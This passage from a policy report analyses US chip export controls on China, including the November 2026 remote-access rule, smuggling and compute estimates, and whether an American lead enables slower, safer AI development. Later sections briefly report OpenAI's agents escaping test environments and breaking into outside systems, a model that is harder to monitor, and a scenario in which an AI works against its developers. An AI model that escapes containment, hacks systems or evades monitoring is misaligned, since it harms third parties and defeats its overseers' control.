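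Beijing's own approval requirement held back early sales, but the January rule still changed the purpose of the controls. The 2023 thresholds limited China to chips weaker than the A100, released in 2020, while the new policy lets it buy chips about one generation behind the best American ones.

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could usually rent one. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion that concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS took the same view in 2014. A Singaporean company could therefore buy Nvidia chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese AI developer, which never took possession of the chips.

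BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect on publication, November 19, while the public can still comment until January 19, 2027. (In its text, "super intelligence" means AI in general.)

The main provision requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre that rents significant compute to Chinese-owned companies. The same rule applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS will decide applications case by case. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, including through intermediate companies.

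"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is the output of about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. Running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, the H100s would take about two years to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-4. They could train Kimi K2 Thinking, which took about a fifth as much computation, in roughly five months. The limit is therefore tight for a company that wants to train a frontier model of late 2026, and looser for one that has learned to train capable models with less computation.

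Several details make the limit harder to avoid, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS counts data centres that share work over a network together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. The rule also covers operators that start renting to Chinese companies after buying the chips, and chips built into foreign-made servers. A data centre that was already over the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

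The controls also have gaps. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. These systems use the same kinds of chips as language models, so inspectors may find it hard to confirm what a rented cluster is being used for. The licence requirement also applies only to an export or a transfer abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

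Operators are likely to dispute how the rule treats rentals to Chinese customers before November. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls", but operators could point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about the legal status of those rentals as "contestable". The dispute matters because BIS could cite the rentals as grounds for refusing an operator new chips.

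A second provision requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, though it still needs a licence if it rents too much compute to Chinese customers. BIS also warned that it might impose import restrictions or stricter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

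The rule's third change closes routes through foreign chip factories. Under the January 2025 rule, a factory had to treat any processor made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better as a restricted AI chip. The factory could overcome this presumption if the American government had approved the chip's designer, or if the factory or one of 24 approved packagers confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without HBM.

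BIS has ruled that a low transistor count no longer exempts a chip from needing a licence if the designer or its parent company is based in China, Russia, another country of concern or one of the five newly restricted countries. Such a chip now needs a licence unless the government has approved its designer. According to South Korea's *Electronic Times*, the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI processor into pieces below the limit and ordering them from a factory in South Korea or Taiwan. The change will also slow down honest small designers in Singapore or Brazil, and the newspaper expects it to hurt South Korean factories and packagers that serve them.

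BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule 18 months after saying it would not enforce it. The repeal left in place the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Why the rule came in November

Lawyers had long expected a rule on remote access, but a scandal probably determined the timing. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The week before BIS released the rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed.

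ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

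*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. This is unusual for an export control and suggests that Commerce had lost some authority over chip policy. It also makes the rule's future harder to predict, because BIS will decide licences case by case and the departments disagree about how strict to be.

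### The bills in Congress

Many members of Congress want stricter controls that a president can't drop so easily. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by the New York Republican Michael Lawler, would extend export control law to the use of chips over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it was not yet law in mid-November. The new rule covers some of the same activity, but the act would give the government stronger legal authority to regulate rentals, because BIS had said in earlier opinions that renting was not an export.

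Senators are considering other proposals, according to ABC News, which doesn't suggest that any is close to passing. One would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. This would most directly affect the H200, since the January rule left those decisions to the administration. Another would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they stay where the buyer said they would. A third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, so that ASML and Tokyo Electron couldn't sell what their American competitors are barred from selling.

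Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

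## What the chip controls have achieved, and whether a lead buys safety

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress was considering new limits in early December 2026. Supporters of stricter limits assume that controls work, and on compute the evidence mostly supports them. China has far less compute than the United States and would probably have a good deal more if it could buy chips freely. It is harder to say whether this has made AI safer.

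### How much compute China has

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. The unit doesn't count memory, so it understates how useful chips like the H20 are.

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China's own count of its computing power was 788 exaflops in June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, so that equals about 800,000 H100s running at their 16-bit speed. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the highest total, partly because it includes computing power that Chinese companies rent.

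| Estimate | What it covers | H100-equivalents, millions | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese official figure, June 2025 | AI computing capacity in China | 0.8 | None given |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 | None given |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 0.29 to 1.6 |
| ChinaTalk | Total, including rented compute | 2.8 | 1.8 to 4.8 |

The smuggled chips alone make the comparison with the United States uncertain. Epoch AI puts them at about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of 22 million H100-equivalents. If the United States held 72% of that, its share of compute since 2022, it had about 8.5 times as much as China. The ratio would be nearly 11 if smuggling were at the bottom of its estimated range, and less than 6 if it were at the top. Published ratios vary almost as much. The Epoch AI shares that Tao quotes give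 a ratio of about five to one. Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese computing clusters cover only verified systems, so China's true total could be higher.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these are equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to measure the cooling units on and around each building. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat that the building has to get rid of, so the cooling units indicate roughly how much power the chips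 could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips would have filled the racks when each building opened.

That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers that figure to between 5 and 6%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

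Z.ai may be bringing a larger Chinese site online. It has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half of Huawei's likely output in 2026, so Z.ai may have trouble getting enough chips to fill the site.

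### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are also much weaker, its output would equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at most. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei and puts its output at 1 to 2% of American production, according to the Hudson Institute.

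Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main reason is that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together, with 384 in one of its systems compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This works for some jobs, but the chips can spend more time waiting for data.

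For now, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei even more than the quality of its processors does. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 to use Chinese-made HBM, with another 750,000 using slower memory and 510,000 using foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American ban of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, it could reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030, which is less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

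In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei's decision a year later is better evidence of the curbs' effect than that claim. The company shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

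DeepSeek's experience shows that weak software adds to Huawei's difficulties. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. According to SemiAnalysis, the Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and the company still generated most of its output on Western hardware. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks. DeepSeek later optimised its V4 model to run on Ascend chips, though how much of the training happened on them is unclear. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's bolder claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

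Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. If they began training their best models entirely on Chinese chips even when they could get Nvidia's, that would be strong evidence that the controls were becoming less effective.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling in two ways. On the export side, it starts with shipments that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody noticed. Its central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10 to 80%. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of black-market sellers by what each one probably sells. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000, which Epoch combines into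 its estimate of 660,000.

If the top of the range, 1.6 million, is correct, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 was smuggled. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the known allegations. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and reporters found tens of thousands fewer chips in Megaspeed's data centres than the company had imported. If either allegation is wrong, the export-side estimate would fall considerably.

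Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

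On December 3, senators questioned Jensen Huang about how chips had reached China and tried to get a better count of them. Huang was chief executive of Nvidia again after a resignation that lasted 11 days, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026). *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses what the hearing left unanswered.

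Renting is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that Chinese customers faced no cap on how much they could rent, even of Nvidia's newest chips, and that cloud companies don't publish the amount. Subtracting Epoch AI's total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, which includes smuggled chips, from ChinaTalk's 2.8 million suggests 0.9 million of rented compute, but the ranges are so wide that the true figure could be far from that. The rule of November 2026 may eventually produce better data, since it requires data centres to find out who owns their customers.

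### What China would have had without the controls

The H20 offers one way to estimate this. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on these chips before Washington blocked them in April 2025, and got the arithmetic of about 220,000 H100s. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes two in which H100s were worth $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. At that price, $18 billion would have bought 720,000. On this product alone, the controls cost China about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or more than a quarter of its stock at the end of 2025. (The loss was smaller for running models, because of the H20's fast memory.)

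Black-market prices are also evidence that the controls have made chips scarce. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and few buyers would pay that if they could get enough legally. Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought Nvidia's chips without them.

The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so these sales would also more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025. But Chinese companies might not have wanted that many chips or been able to pay for them.

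China would have trailed the United States in AI even without chip controls, because its companies have less money to spend. Its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and American technology companies have far larger investment budgets. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling. American spending would probably have pushed that share down even without the controls.

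Beijing has also made the effect of the controls harder to measure. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China itself restricted imports of the chip, so some of its shortage since then has been its own choice.

Without the controls, China would perhaps have had roughly 1.25 to 2 times as much compute by the end of 2025, and would still have been far behind the United States. From Washington's point of view, the limits on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have probably done more lasting good than the limits on finished chips. Smugglers can hide a few servers in a shipment, but Huawei needs millions of memory stacks a year and can't easily find substitutes for the equipment SMIC lacks.

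The controls have held back Chinese compute much more than Chinese models. The US has an advantage of about nine to one in chips, but its models lead by only three to eight months, because ideas spread across borders and Chinese developers have learned to get more out of limited compute. The controls seem to limit how many experiments China can run and how many people can use its models more than they limit the quality of its best model.

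### What the controls have cost

Nvidia's H20 sales fell by about $4 billion from one quarter to the next in mid-2025. In the later quarter it sold none of the chips in China and about $650 million worth elsewhere, but its data-centre computing revenue was still 50% higher than a year earlier. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the cost to the whole chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but doesn't break the figure down. Strong demand elsewhere makes the losses look bearable, though they could hurt more if the AI boom slowed.

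China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, and some carmakers had to stop production. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China would not resume shipments until Nvidia resumed sales to China. A similar exchange led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule that November. Beijing has learned that it can trade minerals for chips, which makes any control less dependable than it appears in the regulations.

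Those who hoped H200 sales would keep China dependent on American technology have also been disappointed. As of spring 2026, Beijing's approval requirement seems to have blocked every order, even though Huawei can't meet existing demand for its own chips.

Critics say the controls are speeding up China's drive to make its own chips. Nvidia improved its software over many years because leading AI companies kept finding faults in it, and Chinese developers who have no alternative to Ascend chips now do this for Huawei's software. Epoch AI considers this a plausible route to better chips but thinks it has barely begun. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, so the controls aren't the only cause. If Huawei's output reached 10% of Nvidia's by 2028, after the stockpiled memory had run out and without foreign HBM, it would be ten times what Epoch AI expects. The critics would then have been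 right that the controls delayed China by only a few years and created a competitor.

### The argument that a lead can pay for caution

Many supporters of the controls want more than a military advantage. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that withholding chips and chipmaking equipment could slow authoritarian governments by a few years, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead.

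*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, imagines a leading American company that is a few months ahead of China when it finds evidence that its best AI is working against it. The lead makes slowing down a much easier choice. In one ending, the company slows down and goes back to a system whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in charge. In the other, it continues because it fears China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

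Parrack makes the argument in terms of compute. "Pacing", in Parrack's sense, means running frontier research below its maximum speed, perhaps by capping the compute companies use for it, while people continue to use AI. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5, because extra experiments and AI researchers bring diminishing returns. It could match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its own compute and put the rest into safety and security.

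The United States as a whole would have even more compute to spare. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and China spends half of its unit on research. If one American lab spent the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times as much as China. If three labs each did so, it would still have 15 times as much.

Parrack also thinks companies might lose little time by slowing down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Slowing down would also give companies time to protect their models. Without that protection, China could steal them and erase much of the American lead overnight.

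However, the nine-to-one ratio is a national average, while individual companies make safety decisions. If Beijing pooled its compute in one project while American companies stayed divided, each American company would have a much smaller advantage, or none, an objection Parrack also raises. Extensive undetected smuggling would also shrink the margin. The argument still holds at six to one, but a government that planned to use up most of its advantage would want to know the true ratio.

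### Whether the leader would spend it

The best evidence for Amodei's view comes from September 2026, when OpenAI paused training and scrapped a release over safety concerns. That month Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development of frontier AI. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop, but it came after the company's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and it isn't clear that the US lead over China influenced the decision.

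An American company's closest rival is usually another American company. Gan's model of three racing companies doesn't include China. Even if the controls stretched the lead over China to several years, OpenAI would still worry about what Anthropic might release next month. Amodei argues that democracies can manage this competition through a common legal framework. That would make chip controls one half of a policy whose other half, a limit on how fast companies at home develop AI, doesn't exist yet. The controls could still help, because a bigger lead weakens the common objection to such a limit that "China won't wait."

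So far the US government has treated the lead as something to protect. Trump called off an AI order in May 2026 because it might have got in the way of that lead. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", and the Cairo Review presents his support for the controls as a reversal. He could reply that the race is now under way and somebody will lead it, but that reply only works if the leader then stops acting as if it were in a race.

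If a leading American company or Congress slowed frontier research for several months before an accident forced it to, and said it could do so because China was far behind, sceptics should take that as good evidence that a lead buys safety. If China's share of compute keeps falling while American companies continue at full speed, supporters of the chip controls should stop presenting them as a safety policy.

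### What the weaker side does

In some game-theory models, a racer who is far behind takes more risks to catch up. There is little real-world evidence of this. One possible example is DeepSeek, which released V3 and R1 without the safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that companies such as Anthropic prioritise. A company that is short of chips has a reason to skimp on testing, since every chip it uses for tests is one it can't use for training or customers. But Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who can borrow safety methods later, and DeepSeek might have released the same models even with twice the compute. Scarce compute also reduces the danger directly, by limiting how many copies of a risky model these companies can run.

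If Beijing let its companies buy large numbers of H200s, outsiders could compare how the same developers tested their models before and after. More safety testing would support the critics' claim that the chip shortage had held safety back. If the developers only trained bigger models, the shortage was probably not the obstacle.

The Cairo Review also argues, too strongly, that the controls prevent any international system for AI safety because such a system needs China. Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, two years after the first sweeping chip controls. But the controls do give Beijing a grievance to raise whenever safety comes up. *Qiushi*'s essay of November 2026 attacked export controls while warning that AI could threaten human survival.

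### Taiwan

The American lead in compute depends on factories in Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing came to believe TSMC's chips were bringing American companies close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider.

One reason to doubt this is that China would suffer badly too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Most of that exposure is unrelated to frontier AI, since chips go into nearly everything China makes. For AI chips, however, the controls are removing a reason for restraint, because China has less to lose in Taiwan when it can buy less there. Many of the processors in Huawei's 910C came from Taiwan's TSMC, while the 950 relies much more on China's SMIC.

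A war that stopped TSMC's production would not remove the chips Americans already own. With Huawei alone producing at its 2026 rate, China would need about 16 years to match the stock the United States had at the end of 2025. Attacking Taiwan to catch up in AI would therefore make little sense today. It would make more sense around 2030 if Chinese factories reached Epoch AI's most optimistic figure for their output, because they could then match that 2025 stock in about a year. The American stock will be much larger by then, but the war would slow its growth.

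So the danger probably depends on how close Beijing thinks superintelligence is, and on how well China's chip industry is doing. The critics' case would be far stronger if there were evidence that Chinese leaders were linking the timing of a move against Taiwan to American progress in AI. It would be weaker if factories in the United States could replace most of TSMC's advanced production, since an attack would then do much less to slow American AI.

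## What the rivalry has done to safety practice so far

Game-theory models predict that rivals will take too little care, but evidence that they have must come from particular decisions, and the motives behind those are hard to see. A company that rushes its safety tests may be worried about China, another American company or a launch date.

The table grades ten decisions by how well the evidence ties them to the US-China rivalry. An effect is documented if safety practice changed and the people responsible gave the rivalry as a reason. It is plausible if practice changed but something else could explain it. If people invoked the rivalry but practice stayed the same, the grade is mere rhetoric.

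| Decision | Link to the US-China rivalry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| White House cuts a planned review of new models from 90 days to 30 | Trump wanted to protect the American lead, but industry also objected | Documented effect |
| OpenAI speeds up releases after DeepSeek's R1 | Its chief executive said so, but there is no sign of skipped tests | Plausible effect |
| Three American developers make safety promises depend on rivals | The clauses cover rivals in any country | Plausible effect |
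| OpenAI overlooks warnings about its models | No direct evidence | Plausible at most |
| House of Representatives backs a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Supporters cited China, but the ban failed | Mere rhetoric |
| White House lets AI companies police themselves | Trump wants American dominance, but also dislikes regulation | Plausible effect |
| Pentagon shrinks its testing office and accepts more risk for speed | Leaders spoke of a race, but also of saving money | Plausible effect |
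| Pentagon blacklists Anthropic | A judge found that the motive was to punish criticism | Plausible at most |
| China softens its draft rules on generative AI | Beijing wanted to catch up, but also wanted growth | Plausible effect |
| Chinese developers publish little about catastrophic risks | They are behind, but Chinese law also points them to other risks | Plausible effect |

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

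OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a set of self-imposed rules about which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it would then need. All three now contain clauses that take account of what competitors do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind had made a broader reservation in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopt similar ones.

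Anthropic made the largest change. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The company dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

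The version in force in early December is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. It separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the second list, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does make two promises to delay, both for models that could replace its entire research staff or that double the pace of AI progress:

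- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay until it can.

The first promise resembles the leader's behaviour in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team takes only as much care as its lead allows. Neither promise covers the situation that people who worry about a race have in mind, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic would still be free to pause in that case, but it could also argue that its own model adds little to the danger that others are already creating. If that argument played a major role in a decision to go ahead,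 the company's board and an independent trust would have to approve the risk report, and Anthropic would have to publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors'.

Anthropic weakened the promise in anticipation of a developer having to pause alone while careless rivals went ahead, which it says has not happened yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, thought Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but appreciated its honesty (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The policy never mentions China, and its clauses would apply equally to Meta and DeepSeek.

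### What the companies did

Companies have behaved both worse and better than their safety frameworks suggest. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week that May. The company launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, when Chinese models were not yet a serious commercial threat.

DeepSeek's R1 affected OpenAI's timetable. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and said the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini a few days later, but it had already announced that model, and a faster launch does not prove that testing was weaker.

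The most serious evidence against OpenAI comes from 2026, though none of it points to China as the reason for the company's conduct. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. After the July attack on Hugging Face, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed the "Critical" threshold in its own framework. Fortune also reported that OpenAI began releasing a new model, Astra, in September, although its own researchers and outside experts had warned that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

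OpenAI paused some of its work after the Hugging Face attack and delayed Astra. It brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis of the attack, according to Fortune. Altman said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

After giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily slowed down. On November 30, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that there had been no security incident. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve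 safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones.

If the American lead over China is three to eight months, a six-week delay is between a sixth and nearly half of it, so Anthropic was willing to risk a noticeable part of that lead. The delay may set the company back by less than six weeks, since it can keep improving its methods while it waits.

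Some safety work has run ahead of schedule. Anthropic had given itself until January 2027 to build an automated system that finds "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company also gave outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. All of this is voluntary, so Anthropic could reverse it if a competitor pulled ahead.

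### China as an argument against regulation

American officials and companies have invoked China far more openly when arguing about laws. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying idea that a country should give up safety rules because speed will bring dominance and dominance will bring security. Abiri argues that if rivals all reason this way, they all end up less secure.

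Abiri gives several examples. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to undermine other countries. A month later OpenAI, advising the White House on its AI plans, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. California passed a safety law for frontier developers that September, so in this case the argument about China did not prevent state regulation.

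The rivalry seems to have had more effect on the White House. Trump abolished the previous administration's safety review in January 2025. In May 2026 a draft order would have brought back a voluntary version, giving the government access to new frontier models for up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing to protect the American lead. The order he signed on June 2 allowed only 30 days. PPC Land reports that the delay followed objections from industry, including the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. Both reasons may be genuine, and it's impossible to say how long the review would have been without competition from China.

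The government then finished the detailed rules for this review in August and refused to publish them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The rules may be stricter than they sound, because Fortune reports that during the 30 days they would limit access to the model for the company's own employees as well as restrict its sale. In June the administration had also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees this as a threat to other developers and argues that the review is voluntary "in name only". The export controls also show that Washington will hold back an American model when officials are worried enough, even during a race.

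Abiri says the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions, and the evidence against them is uneven.

Moving faster may not produce a lasting lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The gap measured in months has been steadier, but it is still short. A supporter of deregulation could reply that if the lead is only a few months, a rule that delays American developers by a few months would erase it. The two sides disagree about whether a short lead is worth much.

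One objection to AI rules is that they slow companies down. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. This reply may hold for rules on reporting and testing, but it can't hold for a rule meant to slow development. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial".

Abiri's argument that moving faster doesn't make a country safer is stronger than the opposing one. Weak safeguards make propaganda and hacking easier in the near term and could later put biological weapons within reach of more people. An American model without safeguards can harm Americans no matter how far behind China is.

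The evidence that the rivalry has weakened safety practice in both countries is weaker, because China has kept binding rules on AI while the United States has been arguing about whether to have any.

### The White House Accord

The American government's main response to the security failures of 2026 was an agreement with the companies. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (in the government's sense of the term) with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

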